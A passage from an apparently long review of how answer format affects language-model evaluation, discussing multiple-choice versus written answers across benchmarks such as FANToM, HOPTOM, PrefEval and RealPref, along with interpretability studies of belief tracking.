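| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Show options one at a time and ask if each is correct | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the written answer to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 matches the written answer to a reference | 0.98 |

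In 85% of the disagreements between ordinary multiple choice and the verified answers, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer (recognition-only items). Showing the options one at a time gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at those accuracies, a π of 0.43 means this method disagreed with the verified result on more than a quarter of the questions. Two formats can therefore give nearly the same average accuracy even when the model is marked correct on different questions.

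For questions answered in ordinary language, human grades served as the standard. Annotators graded 800 responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They compared each response with the reference answer, often using web searches and calculators, and took over a minute per response on average. The analysis kept only questions that two annotators considered specific enough to answer without options and that had one correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

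Model graders given a reference answer, a method called answer matching, agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Model graders without a reference agreed less, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple choice did worse still. This is good evidence for answer matching on questions with short, definite answers, such as "Where does she live?" But a question like "Which restaurant would suit her?" has many good answers, and a grader with one reference could reject most of them.

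The comparison uses written answers as the standard, so it is bound to favour methods that grade them. Chandak and colleagues grant that multiple choice reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests. A low π means that multiple choice is a poor substitute for a test with written answers.

The format also changed how the 17 models ranked. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they had to write their answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best reached only 60%.

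### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested when seeing the answer options helps models. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and several sets of mathematics problems. In one condition, the models wrote answers without options. In another, they saw the options before reasoning. In a two-stage condition, they reasoned about the question without options, then saw the options and chose one.

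Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote answers without any. The gap was larger still for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Lucky guesses explain only part of it. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as the accuracy beyond what written answers plus even guessing would give:

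*E* = *a* − [*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*]

where *a* is the accuracy with options, *w* is the share of questions the model answers correctly in writing and *k* is the number of options. By this measure, reasoning models generally gained most, and the three largest gains among them came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters.

Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the ones that wrote the fewest correct answers without them had the most room to gain. The results therefore don't show that small reasoning models are the best at exploiting tests. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct answers to 77.3% of questions. Guessing among four options on the rest would raise its expected score to 83%, which caps *E* at 17 points. The cap is 37.5 points for a model that writes correct answers to half the questions.

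In only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them had it worked out an answer, failed to find it in the list and taken the closest option. Chandak and colleagues also noticed that models often solve a multiple-choice question as if it were open, then try again or check each option in turn if their answer isn't listed. This probably contributes to the gains too. For example, a model that had settled on Bradford for the woman with no curtains would learn from the list that it was wrong, but nothing in an open-ended test would prompt it to look again.

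Part of the gap may also come from strict grading. Raman and colleagues graded with software rules instead of a model, so a correct answer in unexpected words could be marked wrong. To allow for this, they also gave credit when a model reasoned without the options and then picked the right one. From that score they subtracted what the model could get from the options alone. They could do this only for models able to choose without further reasoning, including the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. All but one of these models still did better when they saw the options before reasoning. Multiple choice was a good proxy for written answers only when models had to finish reasoning before the options appeared.

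Making the wrong options harder didn't reliably help. Reasoning models gained more from seeing only MMLU-Pro's ten options than other models gained from seeing only MMLU's four. Replacing an option with "no other option is correct" worked somewhat better. It cut the reasoning models' lead over other models on options alone from 12.6 points to 5.3. A belief test could do the same by replacing York with "none of these" alongside Leeds, Hull and Sheffield, so that models can't search for York among the options. But reasoning models were biased toward the new option. With the question hidden, they chose it 56% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time.

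### Repairing multiple choice

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue that multiple choice should no longer be the standard format, mainly because picking an answer and producing one are separate skills, and people mostly want models to produce answers. They estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask a model to evaluate or compare something, whereas multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in GPT-4's published evaluation.

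They also object to questions that accept only one answer when several are defensible. In one study they cite, people rated an option marked wrong as the most plausible on more than 20% of common-sense questions. HorizonBench's restaurant owner example has the same problem, because two of the replies to the owner are sensible.

Many of the proposed repairs come from education research:

- Remove the options and ask for a short answer, or keep them and grade the model's explanation as well as its choice.
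- Take points off for wrong answers and let the model abstain, or ask it for a probability on each option.
- Have the same person or model write all the options in the same way, and check them against the rubrics that exam writers use.
- Write pairs of questions with identical options but different correct answers, known as contrast sets.

Contrast sets suit belief tracking especially well. A tester could keep the four cities and write two conversations, one in which the woman moves to York and one in which she considers it but stays in Leeds. Any cue in the options or preference for a position would push the model towards the same answer in both. Unless it guessed correctly, a model that gets both right must have used the conversations. The pair would also detect a model that always avoids the first value, because Leeds is correct in the second conversation. It would not detect a model that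 uses the options as search terms, since that model does read the conversation.

Balepur and colleagues want to keep multiple choice because grading a letter is fast and objective, while they consider free-form evaluation hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. The argument from cost is now weaker, since answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in Chandak and colleagues' experiments. Models write longer responses when they have options to consider. The model rankings also stayed stable across three matching models. But Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader, for example by naming both Leeds and York, and they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores as a safeguard.

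Multiple-choice tests give every model the same options, which makes models easier to compare. However, a model's score can change with the order of the options, their labels or the phrasing of the prompt, so two laboratories may rank the same models differently on the same questions.

The best argument for using multiple-choice questions to test belief tracking is that a well-chosen wrong option identifies a particular error, which is the reasoning behind HorizonBench's outdated replies. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* casts doubt on this, reporting that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its actual mistake. A model might misread a conversation, conclude that someone lives in Bradford, fail to find Bradford among the options and choose Leeds, where the person used to live. The tester would then record an outdated belief that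 the model never expressed. Testers could find out how often this happens by asking for a written answer before showing the options.

### Nine people on the same kind of test

If people showed the same gap between formats, it might only reflect the difficulty of producing an answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared people and models on a text version of Raven's matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of character strings with one missing, and the solver has to work out the rules for the rows and columns. The solver either picks the missing string from eight options or writes one, which software then checks against the rules.

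Nine people did 15 puzzles in each format, in separate sessions. They averaged 43.0% with options and 44.4% without. Some did better in one format and some in the other, with no consistent direction. Models attempted 200 puzzles, and several showed larger differences:

| | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people | 43.0% | 44.4% | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | +6.5 |
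| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% | −17.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% | −13.5 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to format is more a property of models than of the task, but a sample of nine people can't establish that. With 15 puzzles per format, chance alone gives the difference between one person's two scores a standard error of about 18 points, so we would expect differences in both directions whether or not format affects individuals differently. Averaging over nine people reduces the standard error to about 6 points. The 95% interval for the average difference then runs from roughly −10 to +13 points, and it would be wider if people vary in how the format affects them. The results are therefore easily compatible with an effect as large as GPT-5's.

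Chance could also explain the difference between GPT-5's two scores on 200 puzzles, if we treat the scores as independent. The drops for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast are too large for chance to explain. It seems that some models score much lower without answer options and that this small group of people, on average, did not.

The two formats may also have differed in difficulty in other ways. Guessing among eight options should raise a multiple-choice score, and correcting for it lowers the human result from 43% to about 35%, some 10 points below the written result. The written format may have been easier because it accepts any string that obeys the rules, while only one of the eight options is correct. A question about where someone lives has only one correct answer, even in written form. The whole puzzle is also in view, so the experiment provides little evidence about remembering or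 updating a belief.

### What carries over to a supplied conversation

Most of this evidence concerns facts, science and mathematics that models learned in training. The clearest exception is RACE, a reading-comprehension test in Raman and colleagues' collection, because it supplies a passage. But supplying a passage doesn't guarantee that the score depends on reading it. Balepur and colleagues cite research in which people's multiple-choice comprehension scores correlated with what they already knew about the topic.

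Cues in the answer options can inflate a belief-tracking score only if they reveal something about the answer and the model uses them even when it has the conversation. Testers can check the first condition by hiding the conversation. The second probably depends on how hard the conversation is to use. If a user says "I live in York now" two messages before the question, the model has little need to rely on the wording of the options. It is more likely to rely on that wording when the only evidence of where she lives is a remark about curtains in six months of chat.

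A model can work backwards from the options even when they don't give away the answer on their own. If the options are four city names in the same style, the model can still use them to work out which words to look for, so a belief test could pass a choices-only check and still overstate what the model would notice unprompted. Measuring this requires a comparison with written answers, using questions that make sense without their options. More than half the questions in Chandak and colleagues' two benchmarks failed that requirement. Belief questions with one definite answer should meet it more easily, including the questions about nested beliefs (what one character thinks another believes) that HOPTOM poses in both formats.

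Raman and colleagues' two-stage design would help separate the remaining possibilities. The model would read the conversation and write where she lives, then see the four cities and choose one. A switch from Leeds to York would show that the model could use the June message once the options pointed to it. If the model wrote Leeds and kept that answer, the tester would have to ask it what she said in June to find out why.

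## HOPTOM: the same belief questions with and without options

By 2023 researchers were asking belief questions in both formats. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write 256 casual conversations that characters leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes for coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Nobody repeats this when Kailey returns. The tested model reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and must say what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is. The right answer is that Kailey doesn't know.

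In the choice version, the model picks between two statements, one saying that Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever and one saying that she doesn't know. In the free-form version, the model writes an answer, and software measures how close the answer is in meaning to each statement. The answer counts as correct if it is closer to the statement that fits what Kailey heard.

Four more question types ask who knows the information and who could answer a question about it, either as a list of names or as yes or no for each character. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind (its ability to reason about what others know and believe) "illusory" if the model gets one type right and another wrong about the same information. They therefore also report how often a model gets every type right at once. One version of this score leaves out the free-form question, which the human volunteers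 did not answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Choice | Free form | Every type except free form | Every type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3 | 65.3 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 80.6 | 66.7 | 26.6 | 18.4 |
| ChatGPT | 53.5 | 26.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Falcon 40B, told to think step by step | 51.7 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4 | 63.5 | 53.7 | 26.5 |
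| People | 93.8 | not asked | 87.5 | not asked |

Guessing would give 50% on the choice questions, and several models scored well below that. Kim and colleagues had made the wrong statement share more words with the conversation than the right one, and those models apparently chose the statement with more shared words. After training, Flan-T5-XL chose about as well as people do, but its written answers were 30 points worse. Even when it got all the other question types right, it wrote a correct answer only about half the time.

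The free-form scores are hard to trust, though. Falcon's 72.1% was higher than GPT-4's, yet its answers shared few words with the correct statement. Kim and colleagues warn that nonsense, such as a string of characters' names, can score as closer to the correct statement by accident. The software picks whichever of two statements is closer to the model's answer, so a free-form answer can also be marked right by luck. *TactfulToM* (2025), a later benchmark about white lies, matches free-form answers to the nearest option in three ways, one of which uses a model as the grader, but leaves these answers out of its main results.

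Later models do better on FANToM. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, report results from a 2025 study in which o1-preview got all the questions about a piece of information right 44.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 11.1% for GPT-4o. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, raised Qwen3.5-35B's score to 28.0% without its reasoning mode, partly by having it first label who witnessed each remark. A majority vote over nine of the model's attempts scored 10 points lower.

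Wang and Zang (2026), in *ABACUS*, tested a stronger model, Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning, on their own selection of FANToM questions. They paired a fact that a character heard with one that she missed, so a model that always answered "she doesn't know" would fail every pair. Kimi answered 84.5% of the belief questions correctly and got both halves right in 70.0% of pairs. The questions came with answer options, so these results don't show how well Kimi would have answered in its own words.

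### Nested beliefs

The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is about a nested belief, a belief about someone else's belief. With two names it is a second-order question, and each further name adds an order. But adding names doesn't always make a question harder. In an example from *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four people all watch the cake's last move and know that the others saw it too, so "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?"

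Suppose instead that Amy and Ben watch Carol put the cake in the fridge. Ben goes outside, and Amy watches Carol move the cake to the cupboard. Ben sees this through the window, but Amy doesn't notice him. Both now correctly believe the cake is in the cupboard, but Amy thinks Ben believes it is in the fridge. The most recent value was the right answer for the woman who moved from Leeds to York, but it is the wrong answer to where Amy thinks Ben believes the cake is, because her belief about him is out of date.

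You and colleagues measure how much of a question's nesting is real by cutting the chain of names after each person. For the cake, this gives Amy's own belief and then Amy's belief about Ben's. They find the latest event that settles each one. The move to the cupboard settles the first, and the move to the fridge settles the second, because it is the last move that Amy knows Ben saw. For a chain of *k* names, if *s*ⱼ is the event that settles the belief of the first *j* names, the effective order is the number of different events:

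*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}|

In the cake example, *r* is 2, equal to the number of names. When everyone watches the last move together, *r* is 1 however many names the question contains. You et al. checked the most deeply nested questions in three older benchmarks and found that *r* equalled the number of names in 36.2% of those in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM. High scores on such questions may therefore be weak evidence that a model can track nested beliefs.

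To build their own benchmark, HOPTOM, You and colleagues first decided who would see what, then checked that each layer of each question rested on a separate event, and only then wrote the stories. The benchmark has 100 underlying interactions, each told once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. Every story has five certified questions, from first to fifth order, and four controls in which layers share an event or a simpler question has the same answer. A program given the correct record of who saw what for the ten basic plots answered all 90 questions correctly, so the answers do follow from the intended events.

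This construction doesn't remove every shortcut. In the certified questions, the deepest layer depends on one of the earliest events in the story, so a model may answer correctly just by naming an early location. You et al. suggest this as a reason why two of the models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth.

HOPTOM's main test has no answer options. Without extended thinking (a mode in which a model reasons at length before replying), four leading models averaged 73.5% on first-order certified questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. Twenty people who typed answers about three of the stories got 33.3% of the certified questions right, but they could not reread the stories, so their score isn't fairly comparable with the models' scores.

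### 900 questions in both formats

You and colleagues then gave the same models a multiple-choice version of the 900 questions about the narratives. Each question had seven options: the correct answer, five distractors and "I don't know", which was never correct. The distractors were other states mentioned in the story for the same object, sometimes including its true location or the answer to a less nested question. The correct answer appeared equally often in each of the seven positions.

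The last column below adds even guessing on the missed questions to the written score, as Raman and colleagues did.

| Accuracy (%) | Written | With options | Change | Written plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 | 92.4 | +58.4 | 43.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 58.3 | +2.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 44.0 | +9.8 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 30.0 | −6.2 | 45.3 |

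Claude scored lowest when the models wrote their own answers, though the bottom three were within about two points of each other. With options it scored highest, 34 points ahead of the next model. Options helped two models by clearly different amounts, made little difference to a third and hurt the fourth, so no single correction would convert the multiple-choice scores into written ones. Gemini's gain is almost exactly what guessing would produce.

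To check whether the changes could be chance, You and colleagues used McNemar's test, which takes only the questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in the other, and asks whether they favour one format more than coin tosses would. If *b* is the number of recognition-only items and *c* the number of generation-only items, the usual statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

GPT-6 Sol's change was not significant (*p* = 0.12), while the other three were. The *p*-values also allow a rough estimate of how many questions changed result, which can't be read from the scores. GPT-6 Sol got 26 more questions right with options. For that difference to give *p* = 0.12, roughly 270 questions must have changed result, of which about 150 would be recognition-only and 120 generation-only. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives about 85 recognition-only questions and 140 generation-only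 ones.

GPT-6 Sol has almost no format gap, but its result changed between formats on nearly a third of the questions. Some of those results would probably also change between two runs of the written test, and a repeat run would show how many.

The *p*-values may be too small because McNemar's test treats all 900 questions as independent, although the 100 narratives are ten versions of each of ten basic plots, with different names, settings and objects. In the extreme case where the ten versions of a question always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 90 questions. DeepSeek's loss could then easily be due to chance, but Claude's gain would still be far too large for chance to explain.

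### What could explain Claude's 58 points

Claude's gap on HOPTOM is unusually wide, even for tests that favour multiple choice. It is more than three times the gap in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), in which six chatbots answered questions about the day's news in both formats. Over 850 paired items, they scored 86.9% with five options and about 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three model graders marked the answers.

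Guessing can't explain Claude's higher multiple-choice score. Claude missed 594 questions in writing, and its multiple-choice score implies that it picked the right option on at least 526 of those, or 89%. Guessing evenly among the seven options would succeed 14% of the time. If Claude had eliminated five options on every question it missed and guessed between the other two, it would have scored 67% overall. To reach 92.4%, it had to use the options to rule out nearly all the wrong answers.

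The options might have given the answer away to Claude, and You and colleagues don't report a test with the story hidden, which could rule this out. Any giveaway would have to be one that only Claude picked up, because the other three models were given the same options and gained no more than they would from guessing. The distractors also come from the story itself, so none is obviously out of place. The correct answers are evenly spread across positions, so position doesn't explain Claude's gain.

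The options may also have prompted Claude to reason more. The main runs did not request extended thinking, but a model can still write out a few steps before giving its answer, and a list of seven places invites it to check each one. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, shows how much this can matter without any options:

| Accuracy on the 500 certified questions (%) | Written directly | Written with chain of thought | With options |
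|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.2 | 59.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.2 | 43.2 | 33.2 |

Claude's score when it writes answers directly understates its ability to answer without options. Adding options raised its score on these questions by 54 points, and reasoning without options raised it by 24. Reasoning does not account for the other 30 points.

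Extended thinking also raises written scores a lot. The four models averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones with it, compared with 20.0% and 21.9% without. Claude seems to have beaten the extended-thinking averages just by seeing options. It chose correctly on 446 certified questions, and at most 300 of those were at the first three orders, so it got at least 146 of the 200 fourth- and fifth-order questions right, or 73%. A multiple-choice run with extended thinking would show whether options still help once a model has reasoned at length, but You and colleagues don't report one.

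The HOPTOM paper doesn't explain how the written answers were graded. A strict rule might have rejected correct answers because of their wording, and a length limit might have cut off answers that began with an explanation. Claude's result on first-order questions, which ask only what one character believes, looks suspicious for this reason. It got 69.5% of them right when answering directly, against 92.0% for GPT-6 Sol. With chain of thought, it got 93% on the narratives.

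But poor written answers can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's looked much the same. Its direct score was as low as Claude's and chain of thought helped it just as much, yet adding options raised its score only about as much as guessing would. Something about the multiple-choice run was particular to Claude. Perhaps Claude reasoned through the options before choosing, while the other models chose a letter immediately. The length of the replies would show whether this happened.

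The experiment therefore rules out chance and a preference for certain positions as explanations, but leaves others open. You et al. say only that options can supply cues, allow elimination and introduce biases, and they keep the written score as their main measure. That is reasonable for a test of producing answers, but it doesn't make the written score of 34% a good estimate of how well Claude tracks nested beliefs. The multiple-choice score of 92.4% may be too high.

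DeepSeek's loss is also puzzling. Nearly all of it came from the controls, where its score fell from 38.8% to 26.0%. Distractors that match a superficial reading probably didn't cause this, because such a reading often gives the right answer to a control. The model may have chosen "I don't know" too often or favoured certain option letters.

### Hiding the paragraph that decides the answer

To test whether correct answers came from the story, You and colleagues examined two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time, so the model could not draw on that paragraph directly when answering. They then measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. They report this drop in nats; a drop of one nat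 divides the probability by about 2.7.

The most interesting paragraph is the deciding one, which describes the event that determines the answer to the full nested question. In the cake story, that event would be the move to the fridge.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, written | 33% | 25% |
| Accuracy, with options | 45% | 37% |
| Drop when the deciding paragraph is hidden, written | 16.9 nats | 12.5 nats |
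| Drop when the deciding paragraph is hidden, with options | 9.0 nats | 4.0 nats |

These drops are for correct answers. Hiding only the line with the correct option caused a drop of 1.6 to 1.7 nats, so both models used the list as well as the story, but the story mattered more on average.

Gemma's two drops aren't really on the same scale, so the drop with options being about half as large doesn't mean the story matters half as much there. A written answer shares probability with everything else the model might write, while a letter shares it mainly with six others. A model that went from certainty to an even guess among seven letters would lose only about 1.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 7). Gemma lost 9.0 with options, so without the paragraph it would almost certainly have chosen something else.

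Qwen3 relied on the story much less when the nesting was deep. At fifth order, hiding the paragraph that determines the answer lowered its preference for the correct option by only about 1 nat, so it would often have picked the same option without that paragraph. You et al. think it was answering by elimination, though lucky guesses would produce a similar result.

The options seem to have helped a model use the right evidence in at least some cases, although luck could explain nearly all of the gain in both models' scores. If the models had guessed at random on the questions they got wrong in writing, Gemma's score would have risen from 33% to about 43% and Qwen3's from 25% to about 36%. But in the attention results, the deciding paragraph was the most influential one in 74% to 75% of correct choices, which include questions the models had got wrong in writing. If luck was not the main source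 of the gain, the options must also have misled the models on some questions they could answer in writing.

Without options, the models often gave the answer to a less nested question. This accounted for 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's at fourth order, as if a model asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks had answered with what Amy thinks. Across such errors, hiding the paragraph that supported the simpler question's answer had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3. Hiding the paragraph that decided the question actually asked made almost no difference, so the models had used real evidence from the story, but for the wrong person's view.

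This fits with another of You and colleagues' experiments, in which models converted each narrative into a record of who saw what and who knew about it, and a program worked out the nested answer from that record. The four leading models averaged 76.6% on certified questions this way, compared with 55.2% with chain of thought. The models could evidently extract much of the information, but they often failed to combine it when they had to answer alone. Their records were also imperfect, since the program would otherwise have answered every question correctly.

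### How a model looks up one character's belief

For simpler stories, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced almost from start to finish how a model retrieves a character's belief. The stories in their paper, *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, have Bob fill a bottle with beer and Carla fill a cup with coffee. The model has to complete an answer to a question such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" without seeing any options. If the character couldn't know, the right answer is "unknown". Llama-3-70B, the main model they examined, got about 95% of these questions right.

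Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the word "beer". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink's label, then uses that to retrieve the word "beer". They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

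The evidence comes from copying parts of the model's internal state between runs on two stories. In one experiment, the correct answer to the first story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The second story used different drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the final position from the second run into the first. Doing this after layer 56 of the model's 80 changed the answer to "tea", as one would expect. Doing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the answer to neither question.

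"Beer" makes sense if the model's state at that stage contained a label meaning something like "the first drink", and the model had not yet retrieved the word itself. When copied into the first story, the label would refer to the first drink there. A model that was guessing, or just repeating the last drink it had read, would not be expected to answer this way. Recognition can't explain the answer either, because the question had no options.

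The model uses another lookback when the story states who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, the model retrieves information about Carla and uses it to answer questions about Bob. This is a simple form of the problem in FANToM, where the answer depends on whether Kailey was there to hear about the dog.

It is less clear whether the same method could handle nested beliefs. When You and colleagues changed one name in a third-order question and traced the effect through Gemma and Qwen3, the information moved directly from that name to the final position, with little passing through the other names. This would fit a model that looks up several people separately better than one that works out what Amy thinks, then what she thinks Ben thinks, and so on. But they caution that the experiment doesn't rule out such intermediate steps.

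Prakash and colleagues also studied only questions that the model answered correctly, and their instructions explained how characters form beliefs. Each container in their stories is filled only once, so the task never requires choosing between an old value and a new one.

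## PrefEval and RealPref: choosing a suitable reply and writing one

The questions in FANToM and HOPTOM specify the belief that the model has to report, unlike everyday requests. A user who mentioned a peanut allergy last month rarely repeats it when she asks a chatbot for a restaurant, so the chatbot has to recall the allergy and apply it unprompted. The benchmarks PrefEval and RealPref give models the same requests with and without answer options. Models generally do better with options, and much of the reason seems to be that, without options, they fail to apply preferences they can recall.

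### Requests that an ordinary answer gets wrong

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built PrefEval from 1,000 pairs, each containing a user's preference and a later request. They favoured requests that models tended to answer badly if they didn't know the preference. In one pair, the user refuses to drive non-electric cars, then asks for a car that offers luxury and performance.

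Each preference comes in three forms. The user may state it in one sentence. She may reveal it through a choice, such as picking a salad bar over a sandwich shop, a pasta restaurant and a pub because she avoids gluten. Or she may mention it in passing during a longer chat about something else. Up to about 100,000 tokens of real but unrelated conversations then separate the preference from the request.

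In the generation task, the model writes a reply and a model grader checks it against the preference. In the classification task, the model chooses among four recommendations, only one of which fits the preference. The table gives scores for plainly stated preferences, with no extra prompting.

| Text before the request | Models | With options | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6 | 85–95% | about 80% |
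| 3,000 tokens (10 turns) | 6 | 42–74% | 10–17% |
| 23,000 tokens (70 turns) | 4 | 47–57% | 8–12% |
| 84,000 tokens (options), 100,000 (written) | 2 | 46–53% | 7–8% |

Guessing doesn't explain the gap. Correcting the last row for it still leaves 28% to 37% with options. The written scores also collapse too early for forgetting to be the likeliest cause, since they drop below 30% within five turns. (The paper's abstract puts most models below 10% at ten turns, but in its own table five of the six averages are above that.)

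Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks and recommend classification as an efficient substitute for generation. But each point in that correlation is a combination of model, prompting method and conversation length. Both scores fall as conversations get longer and rise when a prompt mentions preferences, so they could correlate even if the tasks ranked the models differently. At 23,000 tokens without extra prompting, Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest of the four classification scores and the lowest generation score, although the generation scores are too close together for their order to mean much.

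### The electric car, with a list and without one

Suppose the options for the car request are a Porsche 911, a BMW M3, a Lexus LC 500 and a Tesla Model S. A model that picks the Tesla may have recalled that the user drives only electric cars. But only the Tesla is electric, so the list itself suggests that her preference is about engines. The model could then look for a remark about engines, or it could pick the Tesla without looking for one, because it is the odd one out.

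Without the list, the same model might recommend the 911 and the M3 and never mention electric cars. That reply ignores her preference, but nothing in the request pointed to that preference, so the reply doesn't show that the model had lost it.

The two tasks also differ in their instructions. In the classification task, the user asks for the option that fits her preference, which indicates that she has one and that it is relevant. The generation task includes no such hint. PrefEval's format gap therefore combines the effect of seeing options with the effect of being told to use a preference.

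### A reminder that doesn't reveal the preference

Another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments tests the hint alone. They added a sentence to the request asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and respect the user's preference, without saying what it was. These are scores for written replies:

| Model and distance | Requests | Unprompted | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 10 turns | All topics | 13.4% | 99.0% |
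| Claude 3 Sonnet, 70 turns | All topics | 7.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 300 turns | All topics | 8.1% | 54.9% |
| o1-preview, 300 turns | Restaurants | 14% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, 300 turns | Restaurants | 5% | 23% |

In PrefEval, after 300 turns, o1-preview could follow nearly every restaurant preference when prompted, but did so unprompted only one time in seven. The model had no answer options to choose from, so recognizing a suitable reply can't explain the improvement with prompting. This is the clearest evidence in PrefEval that retaining a preference and using it unprompted are different abilities.

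The reminder also nearly removes the gap between the two formats at short distances. With the reminder in both prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 99% when writing replies and 96% when choosing from options at ten turns. At about 100,000 tokens, it scored 55% when writing and 74% when choosing, or about 65% after correcting for guessing. Options may help over long distances by showing the model what to look for.

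A lack of initiative doesn't fully explain the low scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2% on the restaurant requests at 300 turns with or without the reminder. Claude 3 Sonnet's written score at that distance rose to 69.8% when a search supplied the five past exchanges most similar to the request, along with a similar reminder. The model had evidently failed to find some preferences on its own.

Results also depended on how the user expressed the preference. With the reminder, Claude 3 Haiku followed 91.7% of stated preferences at ten turns, 80.0% of those revealed by choices and 61.0% of those mentioned in passing.

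### How the grader sorted bad replies

Claude 3 Sonnet answered four yes-or-no questions about each written reply: whether it violated the user's preference, whether it acknowledged a preference, whether it got that preference wrong, and whether it was helpful. The answers define four kinds of error, illustrated here with the electric car request.

| Error | What the reply might do |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the preference | Recommend a 911 without mentioning electric cars |
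| Invented preference | Recommend a 911 because the user "loves V8 engines" |
| Inconsistent | Acknowledge that she drives only electric cars, then recommend a 911 |
| Unhelpful | Apologise for having no record of her preferences |

Without reminders or other added prompts, replies mostly failed in the first way. Adding these prompts reduced those errors but led to more invented preferences and unhelpful replies, especially in long conversations. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish these errors because the tester sees only that the model chose the wrong car.

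The categories have weaknesses. The grader's instructions define a violation as a reply that makes a conflicting recommendation without acknowledging the preference. Read literally, that excludes the inconsistent replies, so the grader may have missed some of them. A reply that only asks the user for more information counts as unhelpful, even when asking would be sensible. A reply that avoids petrol cars by luck counts as correct. People who checked 200 of the grader's decisions found errors in about 5%, which is tolerable when measuring an effect of 85 points but less so when comparing scores of 8% and 12%.

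### RealPref and the odd one out

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealPref, which covers 100 invented users with ten preferences each. Every user also has three more preferences that don't appear in the conversations but follow from the ten. Guo and colleagues consider PrefEval's indirect preferences still fairly direct, such as when a user asks for a gluten-free snack because of a severe intolerance. In RealPref's hardest form, the evidence builds up over several sessions. For example, a woman plans to start going to the gym, says that she zones out on the treadmill, and later describes how much more she enjoyed dancing in a flash mob.

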